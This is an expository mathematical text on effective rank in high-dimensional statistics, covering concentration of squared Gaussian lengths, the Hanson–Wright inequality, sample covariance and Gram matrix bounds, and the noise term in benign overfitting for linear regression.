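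The probability that the vector is unusually short is easier to bound. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, the squared length is at least $1 - 2\sqrt{t/R_0}$ times its mean. This bound has no $r_0$ term because $g_i^2$ cannot be negative, so a single direction's contribution can fall below its mean by at most $\lambda_i$, although it can exceed its mean by any amount.

### Why typical and rare deviations depend on different ranks

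Typical variation combines small contributions from all directions. Their variances add, and each is proportional to $\lambda_i^2$. The sum of these squares is the denominator of $R_0$.

A very large excess usually comes instead from an extreme coordinate in a direction of the highest variance. The chance that $\lambda_1g_1^2$ exceeds a large number $s$ falls roughly as $e^{-s/(2\lambda_1)}$. For an excess equal to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mean, $s = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, so the chance falls roughly as $e^{-\varepsilon r_0/2}$. The spread of the smaller eigenvalues affects only the factors multiplying this exponential.

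*Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems* (2016) puts the bound in a form that shows both regimes in one exponent. In terms of the effective ranks, it is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\lVert x\rVert^2 > (1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\,(1/R_0 + \varepsilon/r_0)}\right) .$$

For small $\varepsilon$ the exponent is about $-\varepsilon^2R_0/4$, as for a bell curve. For large $\varepsilon$ it is about $-\varepsilon r_0/4$, which falls much more slowly as $\varepsilon$ grows.

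In Laurent and Massart's version, the two terms are equal at $t = r_0^2/R_0$, which is $r_0(\Sigma^2)$ by Bartlett and colleagues' relation $r_0(\Sigma)^2 = r_0(\Sigma^2)R_0(\Sigma)$. In the running example this is about 5, so the $r_0$ term is larger for events rarer than about 1 in 150. For the spectrum $1/i$, it becomes larger at about 1 in 5. For the 20,000 equal small eigenvalues, it becomes larger only at a probability of $e^{-20{,}000}$, which is too small to matter in practice.

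The next table gives the relative excesses that a squared length surpasses with probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. Laurent and Massart's bound is in brackets.

| Eigenvalues | $R_0$ | $r_0$ | Standard deviation | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal to 1; 20,000 equal to 0.0005 | 45 | 15 | 21% | 67% (125%) | 206% (295%) |
| $1/i$ for $i$ up to 10,000 | 58 | 9.8 | 19% | 63% (150%) | 240% (380%) |
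| The 20,000 small ones alone | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1% | 2.3% (3.1%) | 4.8% (5.4%) |

Of the spectra in the first two rows, $1/i$ has the larger $R_0$, and its squared length varies slightly less in ordinary draws. But its $r_0$ is smaller, and its one-in-a-million draws are longer relative to the mean. The bound is up to about 2.4 times too large in these cases, but it is close when the spectrum is flat.

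Bounds like this one, with a square-root term for common deviations and a linear term for rare ones, are called Bernstein-type inequalities. Koehler and colleagues observe that both definitions of effective rank follow from applying Bernstein's inequality to $\lVert x\rVert^2/\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$. In a paper on classification, *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020), Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu call the same two ratios "effective dimensions". The ratios again arise from the tails of weighted sums of squared normal variables.

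If only the order of magnitude matters, $R_0$ alone is enough. Since $R_0 \le r_0^2$, the term $2t/r_0$ is at most $2t/\sqrt{R_0}$, so the whole bound is at most $2(\sqrt t + t)/\sqrt{R_0}$. So when $R_0$ is large, almost all draws have nearly the same length.

### The Hanson–Wright inequality

The squared length is one example of a quadratic form, $z^\top Az = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}z_iz_j$, in a vector $z$ of independent coordinates. The Hanson–Wright inequality covers every such form and does not require normal coordinates. It needs them to have mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails no heavier than those of a normal variable of comparable variance. A number $K$ measures how heavy these tails are. In the version proved by Rudelson and Vershynin (2013), in *Hanson-Wright inequality and sub-gaussian concentration*, there is a universal constant $c > 0$ such that, for every $s \ge 0$,

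$$\mathbb{P}\big(\lvert z^\top Az - \mathbb{E}\,z^\top Az\rvert > s\big) \le 2\exp\left[-c\min\left(\frac{s^2}{K^4\lVert A\rVert_F^2},\ \frac{s}{K^2\lVert A\rVert}\right)\right] .$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The operator norm $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches a vector. For the squared length, $A$ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, so $\lVert A\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ and $\lVert A\rVert = \lambda_1$. If the coordinates of $z$ have variance 1, setting $s = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ turns the two norms into the two ranks:

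$$\mathbb{P}\big(\lvert\lVert x\rVert^2 - \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\rvert > \varepsilon\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\big) \le 2\exp\left[-c\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2R_0}{K^4},\ \frac{\varepsilon r_0}{K^2}\right)\right] .$$

Rudelson and Vershynin's proof treats the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of $A$ separately. The diagonal part is a weighted sum of independent squares, to which Bernstein's inequality applies. For the off-diagonal part, which contains products of different coordinates, they split the coordinates at random into two groups and keep the products that take one coordinate from each. With the first group fixed, the sum of these products is a linear function of the second group, which is easy to bound.

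Ziemann (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of The Hanson-Wright Inequality*, avoids the random split by replacing the coordinates one at a time with Gaussian ones. This also gives explicit constants, which are smaller if $A$ has zeros on its diagonal.

### What changes for non-Gaussian vectors

Suppose that the independent coordinates $z_i$ have variance 1 and a common fourth moment $m_4$, but are not normal. Then $\lVert x\rVert^2$ still has mean $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, and its relative variance becomes $(m_4 - 1)/R_0$. The factor $m_4 - 1$ can be far from its Gaussian value of 2.

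If each $z_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then $m_4 = 1$ and every draw has exactly the same length, whatever the effective rank. Now suppose that $z_i$ is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise $+10$ or $-10$ with equal probability. It still has variance 1 and is sub-Gaussian because it is bounded, but $m_4 = 100$. The squared length of the 20,000 small coordinates then varies by 7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the Gaussian case.

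The Hanson–Wright bound can also be far from sharp for variables that almost always take the same value. *Uniform Hanson-Wright type concentration inequalities for unbounded entries via the entropy method* (2018) considers variables that equal 1 with a small probability $\delta$ and 0 otherwise, with their mean subtracted. For moderate deviations, the ratio of the Hanson–Wright bound to the paper's bound grows without limit as $\delta$ goes to zero.

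Independence matters more than the exact shape of the distribution. Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide whether to multiply a Gaussian vector by $\sqrt2$ or by 0. The covariance is still $\Sigma$, and every projection is still sub-Gaussian. But half the draws have length zero and the rest have, on average, twice the original squared length, so the lengths are not similar however high the effective rank is.

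Without independence, one side of the bound survives. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, assume only that $\mathbb{E}\exp(\alpha^\top z) \le \exp(\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\tau^2/2)$ for every fixed vector $\alpha$. They show that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 \le \tau^2\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + 2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)\,t} + 2\lambda_1t\right) .$$

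The coin-toss example satisfies the assumption with $\tau^2 = 2$, so the upper bound still holds when the squared length is doubled. The assumption gives no lower bound on the length, and no positive lower bound exists in this example. Bartlett and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the vector's coordinates along the eigenvectors are independent and sub-Gaussian, which is true of Gaussian vectors.

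### Two independent draws

Let $x$ and $y$ be independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $\Sigma$, and let $h_i$ be the standard normal numbers that generate $y$. Their inner product is

$$x^\top y = \sum_i\lambda_ig_ih_i .$$

Each product $g_ih_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the inner product has mean 0 and variance $\sum_i\lambda_i^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. Its typical size is therefore

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\sqrt{R_0}} .$$

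When $R_0$ is large, two independent samples both have squared length close to $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{R_0}$ in absolute value. They are therefore nearly equal in length and nearly orthogonal.

For the 20,000 small directions of the running example, the typical inner product is 0.07 and the squared lengths are about 10, so the angle typically differs from a right angle by about 0.4 degrees. Including the five large directions raises the typical inner product to 2.2 and the average squared length to 15, and the angle then typically differs from a right angle by roughly 9 degrees.

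Large inner products are also rare. If one stacks the $g_i$ and $h_i$ into a single vector, $x^\top y$ becomes a quadratic form whose matrix has zeros on its diagonal, so Ziemann's smaller constants apply. The matrix has squared Frobenius norm $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/2$ and operator norm $\lambda_1/2$, which gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\lvert x^\top y\rvert \ge \eta\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\big) \le 2\exp\left[-\min\left(\frac{\eta^2R_0}{4},\ \frac{\eta r_0}{3}\right)\right] .$$

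For the small directions alone, the chance that the inner product reaches 5 per cent of the average squared length is below 1 in 100,000.

Distances between samples are nearly constant as well. The difference $x - y$ is Gaussian with covariance $2\Sigma$, which has the same effective ranks as $\Sigma$. Its squared length has mean $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ and the same relative standard deviation, $\sqrt{2/R_0}$. In the small directions, two samples each lie about 3.16 from the origin and 4.47 from each other, so they and the origin nearly form an isosceles right triangle.

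Two samples are very unlikely to be close together if $r_0$ is large. Rudelson and Vershynin show that, for any fixed point, the chance that $x$ lies within $\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$ of it is at most $2\exp(-c\,r_0/K^4)$. The fixed point can be another sample because the samples are independent. But many small inner products can add up, so near-orthogonality of each pair does not determine how all $n$ samples behave together.

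## What does effective rank say about many Gaussian vectors at once?

The matrix $X$ of training inputs can be multiplied by its transpose in two orders. The sample covariance $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/n$ has one row per feature, and statisticians use it to estimate $\Sigma$. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ has one row per sample. Up to the factor $n$, the two have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If $r_0$ is much smaller than $n$, the sample covariance is close to $\Sigma$. If $r_0$ is much larger than $n$, the sample covariance is a poor estimate, but the Gram matrix is close to $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ times the identity. Benign overfitting requires the Gram matrix of the tail to be close to a multiple of the identity in this way.

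### Effective rank below the sample size

For Gaussian data, Koltchinskii and Lounici determined the expected error of the sample covariance up to constant factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert \asymp \lVert\Sigma\rVert\,\max\left(\sqrt{\frac rn},\ \frac rn\right).$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means that the ratio of the two sides lies between two positive constants that don't depend on the covariance, sample size or number of features. Here $r$ is the version of effective rank defined as $(\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert)^2/\lVert\Sigma\rVert$, which is within a constant factor of $r_0$. The upper bound also holds for sub-Gaussian data. *Sharp Debiasing for Smooth Functional Estimation in Banach Spaces* (2026) shows that the error can be of a larger order when the tails are heavier.

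In the running example, $r_0 = 15$ and $n = 200$, so the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.075} \approx 0.27$. The actual error is about 0.4, or 40 per cent of the largest eigenvalue.

A single sample rarely gives an error far from this average. Let $M$ be the mean or the median of the error. For every $t \ge 1$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\big|\,\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert - M\,\big| \le C\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert\,\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{\max(r,n)}{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac tn},\ \frac tn\right) ,$$

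where $C$ is a universal constant. When $r \le n$, the right-hand side doesn't contain $r$ at all. The typical error then depends on the effective rank, but the bound on its fluctuations is of order $\lVert\Sigma\rVert/\sqrt n$ for every spectrum.

### How the dimension disappeared from the bound

Earlier bounds contained the number of features $p$. Stojnic (2026), in *Precise sample covariance spectral norm error*, traces the problem to 1990s work on the volume of convex bodies. The table shows how many samples successive bounds require for a small relative error, ignoring constants.

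| Leading term of the bound | Samples needed | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| $p/\sqrt n$ | $p^2$ | 400 million |
| $\sqrt{p/n}$ | $p$ | 20,005 |
| $\sqrt{r\log p/n}$ | $r\log p$ | 149 |
| $\sqrt{r/n}$ | $r$ | 15 |

The bound with $\sqrt{p/n}$ is sharp when all eigenvalues are equal, since $r$ is then about $p$. Both this bound and the one with $\log p$ are useless in infinite dimensions.

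The logarithm came from general inequalities for random matrices. *Structured Random Matrices* (2016) explains its origin with the noncommutative Khintchine inequality, which bounds the norm of a symmetric Gaussian matrix $Y$ with mean zero and $m$ rows:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Y\rVert \le C\sqrt{\log m}\;\lVert\mathbb{E}\,Y^2\rVert^{1/2} .$$

Suppose $Y$ is diagonal with independent standard normal diagonal entries. Its norm is the largest of $m$ normal numbers in absolute value, which grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$, while $\mathbb{E}\,Y^2$ is the identity. The inequality therefore needs the logarithm to cover every Gaussian matrix. But if $Y$ is symmetric with independent standard normal entries on and above the diagonal, its norm is about $2\sqrt m$, and the inequality overstates it by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log m}$. The sample covariance has more structure than a general Gaussian matrix, and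 Koltchinskii and Lounici used that structure to remove the logarithm.

### Why the error has this size

Since $\hat\Sigma - \Sigma$ is symmetric, its norm is the largest value, over all unit vectors $u$, of

$$\left\lvert\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (x_j^\top u)^2 - u^\top\Sigma u\right\rvert .$$

For one fixed $u$, this is the error of an average of $n$ independent terms, and it is typically of order $u^\top\Sigma u/\sqrt n$. Bounding the error in all directions at once is harder. The traditional method covers the unit sphere with a net, a finite set of points such that every unit vector is close to one of them. In $p$ dimensions the net may need about $9^p$ points, and controlling the error at that many points makes the bound depend on $p$.

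Such a net is wasteful because it covers low-variance directions as finely as high-variance ones. Koltchinskii and Lounici instead used generic chaining, a method of Talagrand's that combines nets at many scales. It measures the distance between two directions $u$ and $w$ by the standard deviation of $x^\top(u-w)$, so low-variance directions add little to the total complexity, $\gamma$. A theorem of Mendelson's bounds the expected error by a constant times

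$$\max\left(\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert}\,\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt n},\ \frac{\gamma^2}{n}\right) .$$

Another theorem of Talagrand's bounds $\gamma$ by a constant times the expected maximum of $x^\top u$ over unit vectors $u$. This maximum is the length of $x$, and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert \le \sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert\,r}$. Substituting this bound for $\gamma$ gives the two terms of the theorem.

The lower bound needs only elementary tools. In the Euclidean case, one can look at what the error matrix does to the top eigenvector $v_1$. The component of $(\hat\Sigma - \Sigma)v_1$ perpendicular to $v_1$ is

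$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (x_j^\top v_1)\,x_j' ,$$

where $x_j'$ is the part of $x_j$ perpendicular to $v_1$. For Gaussian data, $x_j'$ is independent of $x_j^\top v_1$. The sum is therefore a random combination of independent vectors, with a typical length of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1\,(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \lambda_1)}{n}} = \lambda_1\sqrt{\frac{r_0-1}{n}} .$$

If $r_0$ is close to 1, this is too small to be useful, but the error in estimating the variance along $v_1$ is of order $\lambda_1/\sqrt n$. If $r_0$ is at least $2n$, a single sample is enough to prove the bound, because the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$ is at least $\lVert x_1\rVert^2/n$, which averages $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n = \lambda_1r_0/n$. Subtracting $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ leaves an error of order $\lambda_1r_0/n$.

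Proving the deviation inequality takes an extra step. By a standard result, a function of independent normal numbers stays close to its median if small changes in those numbers have only a limited effect on it. The error norm is quadratic in the data, so the effect of a small change has no uniform limit. Koltchinskii and Lounici therefore cut the norm off above some level, apply the result to the truncated version, and use the bound this gives to lower the level. They repeat this until further rounds bring no improvement.

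Han (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Error of Sample Covariance*, found the best constants:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert \le \left(1+\frac{C}{\sqrt{r_0}}\right)\lVert\Sigma\rVert\left(2\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{n}}+\frac{r_0}{n}\right) .$$

When $\Sigma$ is the identity, the last bracket is $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2 - 1$. This agrees with the Bai–Yin law, under which the largest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$ approaches $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$ as $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion. Stojnic derives the exact error for general covariances in the same limit. His formula can be used to calculate, for example, how much the error falls if the sample size doubles, which the order of magnitude alone does not determine.

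### Effective rank above the sample size

If $r_0$ is much larger than $n$, the relative error of $\hat\Sigma$ is of order $r_0/n$. Estimating $\Sigma$ by zero, without using the data, gives a smaller relative error of exactly 1. For the 20,000 small directions of the running example, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is about 0.06, roughly 121 times the true value of 0.0005.

The Gram matrix is far more predictable. Let $z_i$ be the vector of the $n$ standard normal numbers that the samples have along $v_i$. Then

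$$XX^\top = \sum_i\lambda_i\,z_iz_i^\top, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,XX^\top = (\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)\,I ,$$

because each $z_iz_i^\top$ has the $n$ by $n$ identity as its mean.

High effective rank makes any two samples nearly orthogonal, but this alone does not guarantee that the Gram matrix is far from singular. In the small directions, a sample has a squared length of about 10. Its inner product with another sample averages 0.056 in absolute value, which adds up to about 11.2 over the 199 other samples. Because 11.2 exceeds 10, a bound that ignores the signs of the inner products cannot rule out a zero eigenvalue. The signs are random, however, so the inner products mostly cancel.

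A net on the sphere in $n$ dimensions takes the cancellation into account. For a unit vector $v$ in $\mathbb{R}^n$,

$$v^\top XX^\top v = \lVert X^\top v\rVert^2, \qquad X^\top v = \sum_j v_jx_j .$$

The combination $X^\top v$ is a Gaussian vector with covariance $\Sigma$, so its squared length has the same distribution as that of a single input. By Laurent and Massart's bounds, this squared length therefore differs from $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ by at most a fraction $2\sqrt{t/R_0} + 2t/r_0$ of $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t}$.

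There is a net of at most $9^n$ unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within $1/4$ of one of them. With $t = 3n$, the probability that the bound fails for at least one vector in the net is at most $2\cdot 9^n e^{-3n}$, which is less than $2e^{-0.8n}$.

It remains to pass from the net to the whole sphere. Let $E = XX^\top/\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - I$, and let $v$ be a unit eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, $\lVert E\rVert$. Some net point $w$ makes an angle $\theta$ with $v$ for which $\cos\theta \ge 31/32$. Splitting $w$ into its parts along and perpendicular to $v$ gives

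$$\lvert w^\top Ew\rvert \ge \lVert E\rVert\,(\cos^2\theta-\sin^2\theta) \ge 0.87\,\lVert E\rVert .$$

Dividing the bound on the net by 0.87 and rounding up slightly, we get

$$\left\lVert\frac{XX^\top}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}-I\right\rVert \le 4\sqrt{\frac n{R_0}}+\frac{7n}{r_0}$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-0.8n}$. Compared with the bound for one vector, $t$ has become a multiple of $n$, because the net contains exponentially many directions.

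For the 20,000 small directions, this guarantees a relative error of at most 0.47. The true value is smaller, and one can find it by exchanging samples and dimensions. Since these eigenvalues are all equal, $XX^\top$ divided by its tail trace is the average of 20,000 matrices $z_iz_i^\top$. It is therefore the sample covariance of 20,000 vectors in 200 dimensions with identity covariance, and the leading terms of Han's bound give

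$$2\sqrt{\frac{200}{20{,}000}}+\frac{200}{20{,}000} = 0.21 .$$

By the Bai–Yin law, the eigenvalues of the tail Gram matrix lie roughly between $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$ and $(1+0.1)^2 = 1.21$ times the tail trace.

The next table compares four spectra at $n = 200$. The last two columns give the approximate smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, divided by $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$.

| Eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ | $\sqrt{n/R_0}$ | $n/r_0$ | Smallest | Largest |
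|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 equal to 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 400 equal to 0.0375 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 1 equal to 1; a million equal to 0.0001 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 3.0 |
| 5 equal to 1; 20,000 equal to 0.0005 | 2.1 | 13 | 0.54 | 17 |

The spectrum with a million small eigenvalues shows why $R_0$ alone is not enough. Its one large eigenvalue adds $z_1z_1^\top$ to the Gram matrix, which has an eigenvalue of about 200, compared with about 100 from all the other directions together. The relative error is close to $n/r_0$.

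### The tail Gram matrix

A few large eigenvalues can therefore spoil the conditioning of the whole Gram matrix, as they do in the running example. Bartlett and colleagues separate them from the rest. Write $A_k = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_iz_iz_i^\top$ for the tail Gram matrix and $S_k = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$ for the tail trace, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_n$ denote the largest and smallest eigenvalues of an $n$ by $n$ matrix. Their Lemma 9 states that, with probability at least $1-2e^{-n/c}$,

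$$\frac1c\,S_k - c\,n\lambda_{k+1} \le \mu_n(A_k) \le \mu_1(A_k) \le c\,(S_k+n\lambda_{k+1}) .$$

The constant $c$ depends only on how heavy the sub-Gaussian tails are. The proof also uses a net of at most $9^n$ points. The larger effective rank drops out because

$$\sqrt{n\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2} \le \sqrt{n\lambda_{k+1}\,S_k} \le \frac12\left(\eta S_k+\frac{n\lambda_{k+1}}{\eta}\right)$$

for every $\eta > 0$, so a small multiple of the tail trace and a large multiple of $n\lambda_{k+1}$ can absorb the term with the squares. This simplifies the condition, but the lemma no longer shows how close to equal the eigenvalues are.

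If $r_k \ge bn$ for a large enough constant $b$, then $n\lambda_{k+1}$ is at most $S_k/b$, and the tail trace dominates both ends of the inequality. Lemma 10 draws the conclusion, with a new constant $c$:

$$\frac1c\,S_k \le \mu_n(A_k) \le \mu_1(A_k) \le c\,S_k .$$

All $n$ eigenvalues of the tail Gram matrix then agree up to a constant factor. For Gaussian data, the explicit bound above shows that $b = 30$ is enough to keep the smallest one positive, because $4/\sqrt{30}+7/30$ is about 0.96. The condition allows the tail eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ to differ widely, provided none is too large a share of the tail trace.

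Lemma 10 also describes the full Gram matrix. Restoring the head adds a positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most $k$ to $A_k$. This cannot lower any eigenvalue, and it can raise at most $k$ of them above $\mu_1(A_k)$. So in the running example, 195 of the 200 eigenvalues stay between about 8.1 and 12.1, and the other five are around 200.

A tail effective rank of at least order $n$ is also necessary for $A_k$ to be well conditioned. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression* that if $\mu_1(A_k)/\mu_n(A_k)$ is at most $L$ with reasonable probability, then $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n/L$. For Gaussian data, this holds because the largest eigenvalue of $A_k$ is at least $\lambda_{k+1}\lVert z_{k+1}\rVert^2$, which is about $n\lambda_{k+1}$, and the smallest is at most the average eigenvalue, which is about $S_k$. Their ratio is therefore at least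 about $n/r_k$.

### Effective rank as a geometric dimension

The bound on the Gram matrix is a case of a theorem in convex geometry. Dvoretzky proved that every convex body of high enough dimension has slices that are nearly round, and Milman found how large their dimension can be. Bartl and Mendelson (2021), in *Random embeddings with an almost Gaussian distortion*, state a version for random images. Let $T$ be a convex body in $\mathbb{R}^p$ that is symmetric about the origin, let $g$ be a standard normal vector, and define

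$$\ell_\ast(T) = \mathbb{E}\sup_{t\in T}\lvert g^\top t\rvert, \qquad d_T = \sup_{t\in T}\lVert t\rVert, \qquad k_\ast(T) = \left(\frac{\ell_\ast(T)}{d_T}\right)^2 .$$

The number $\ell_\ast(T)$ measures the average width of the body, and $d_T$ is the distance from the origin to its farthest point. Let $G$ be a matrix with $n$ rows of independent standard normal entries. If $n$ is at most a small constant times $k_\ast(T)$, then with high probability the image $GT$ in $\mathbb{R}^n$ lies between two balls whose radii are both close to $\ell_\ast(T)$. The constant depends on how close to $\ell_\ast(T)$ the radii must be. Up to constants, $k_\ast(T)$, called the Dvoretzky dimension, is the largest dimension in which a random image of $T$ is close to a ball.

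For regression, the relevant body is the ellipsoid with semi-axes $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, the image of the unit ball under $\Sigma^{1/2}$. Its average width is the expected length of a Gaussian vector with covariance $\Sigma$, and its longest semi-axis is $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, so $k_\ast$ is exactly the effective rank of Koltchinskii and Lounici. Lecué and Shang (2023), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, apply this to the tail and conclude that $r_k$ is, up to constant factors, the Dvoretzky dimension of the tail ellipsoid.

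The data matrix $X = G\Sigma^{1/2}$ performs the random mapping. It sends the unit ball to an ellipsoid in $\mathbb{R}^n$ whose semi-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. This ellipsoid is nearly round exactly when those eigenvalues are nearly equal, that is, when the Gram matrix $XX^\top$ is well conditioned. Lecué and Shang show that if $n$ is at most a small constant times the Dvoretzky dimension, every eigenvalue of the tail Gram matrix lies within 50 per cent of $\ell_\ast^2$.

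The full covariance of the running example has an effective rank of about 15, so the theorem predicts round images only in very few dimensions. With two samples, the image is an ellipse with typical semi-axes of about 3.5 and 4.2. With 200 samples, the semi-axes range from about 3 to about 16. If only the small directions remain, all 200 semi-axes lie between about 2.8 and 3.5.

This geometry also connects the cases of low and high effective rank. Bartl and Mendelson say that a random map into fewer than about $k_\ast$ dimensions erases the body's structure, because any two bodies with similar average width and diameter have nearly the same image. A map into more dimensions preserves some of the structure, and they measure how much by comparing squared lengths before and after applying $G/\sqrt n$. For the ellipsoid, this means comparing $u^\top\Sigma u$ with $u^\top\hat\Sigma u$, and their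 general bound reduces to the upper bound in the Koltchinskii–Lounici theorem.

*Quantitative characterization of Gaussian small ball probabilities* (2026) shows that the image can still contain a ball of radius comparable to $\ell_\ast$ in dimensions where it no longer fits inside one. In the running example with 200 samples, five semi-axes have length around 14, so the image extends far outside a ball of radius $\ell_\ast$, which is about 3.8. The shortest semi-axis is still about 2.8 because the 20,000 small directions extend the image in every direction.

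## Why does a high-rank tail make fitted noise harmless?

If the tail Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, so is its inverse, and the error from fitted noise depends on the data mainly through that inverse. Bartlett and colleagues used this to bound the error from above and below. Let $k^\ast$ be the split index, the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$. If $k^\ast$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, fitting the noise adds to the excess risk an amount within constant factors of

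$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^\ast}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^\ast}}\right) .$$

The head accounts for $k^\ast/n$ and the tail for $n/R_{k^\ast}$. In the running example, $k^\ast = 5$ and $R_5 = 20{,}000$, so the estimate is

$$\frac{5}{200}+\frac{200}{20{,}000} = 0.025+0.010 = 0.035$$

times the noise variance. The numerical approximation of Hastie and colleagues gave 0.033 for the same problem, so the constant factors are close to 1 here.

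### The exact statement

This is the part of Theorem 4 in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that concerns noise; the rest concerns the signal. The theorem assumes that $x$ has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, and that the noise has variance at least $\sigma^2$ for every $x$ and sub-Gaussian tails with parameter $\sigma_y^2$. For Gaussian noise, $\sigma_y^2 = \sigma^2$. Under these assumptions, there are constants $b, c, c_1 > 1$ with the following properties.

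- If $k^\ast \ge n/c_1$, the expected excess risk is at least $\sigma^2/c$.
- If $k^\ast < n/c_1$, the expected excess risk is at least $(\sigma^2/c)\,(k^\ast/n+n/R_{k^\ast})$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the noise contributes at most $c\log(1/\delta)\,\sigma_y^2\,(k^\ast/n+n/R_{k^\ast})$, provided that $\log(1/\delta) < n/c$.

The constants depend only on how heavy the tails of the features are. Bartlett and colleagues prove that suitable constants exist but give no values for them, so 0.035 is a rough estimate rather than a guaranteed bound. The theorem still shows that the noise error vanishes as the sample grows exactly when both $k^\ast/n$ and $n/R_{k^\ast}$ go to zero.

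The factor $\log(1/\delta)$ allows for an unlucky draw of the noise. For given inputs, the noise error is a quadratic form in the noise, and its average is the variance term that the rest of the proof bounds. The chance that the error exceeds $4t+2$ times this average is at most $e^{-t}$. For 99 per cent confidence, $4t+2$ is about 20.

Lecué and Shang removed this factor for Gaussian features and Gaussian noise. Their bound has a fixed size and fails with probability at most $c_0e^{-c_1k^\ast}$, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are their own constants. This probability is small only if $k^\ast$ is large. They also point out that if an estimator's error bound fails with probability only $e^{-c_0n}$, whatever the true weights are, the bound must be at least a constant times $\sigma^2$, so it is impossible to guarantee benign overfitting with a probability that close to 1.

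### From a trace to a sum over directions

The average noise error is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(C)$, where

$$C = (XX^\top)^{-1}X\Sigma X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1} .$$

As before, $z_i$ holds the $n$ standard normal numbers for direction $v_i$, so $Xv_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,z_i$. Writing $A$ for the Gram matrix, we have

$$A = XX^\top = \sum_i\lambda_i\,z_iz_i^\top, \qquad X\Sigma X^\top = \sum_i\lambda_i^2\,z_iz_i^\top ,$$

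and the trace becomes a sum with one term for each eigendirection:

$$\mathrm{tr}(C) = \sum_i\lambda_i^2\,z_i^\top A^{-2}z_i .$$

The eigenvalue appears squared because fitting and prediction each contribute one factor of $\lambda_i$. Fitting the noise changes the estimated weight along $v_i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,z_i^\top A^{-1}\boldsymbol\varepsilon$, which has variance $\sigma^2\lambda_i\,z_i^\top A^{-2}z_i$, so the noise changes the weight little in a direction with little variance. The excess risk multiplies this variance by $\lambda_i$ again, because an error along $v_i$ matters in proportion to the variance of new inputs in that direction.

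The terms are still hard to evaluate, because $z_i$ also appears inside $A$. Let $A_{-i} = A-\lambda_iz_iz_i^\top$ be the Gram matrix of the data with direction $i$ deleted. This matrix is independent of $z_i$. Write $u_i = A_{-i}^{-1}z_i$. Multiplying out gives

$$A\,u_i = \left(A_{-i}+\lambda_iz_iz_i^\top\right)u_i = (1+q_i)\,z_i, \qquad q_i = \lambda_i\,z_i^\top u_i ,$$

and therefore $A^{-1}z_i = u_i/(1+q_i)$. This is a case of the Sherman–Morrison formula, which describes how an inverse changes when one adds a matrix of rank one. Each term of the trace is now

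$$\lambda_i^2\,\lVert A^{-1}z_i\rVert^2 = \frac{\lambda_i^2\,\lVert u_i\rVert^2}{(1+q_i)^2} = h_i^2\;\frac{\lVert u_i\rVert^2}{(z_i^\top u_i)^2}, \qquad h_i = \frac{q_i}{1+q_i} .$$

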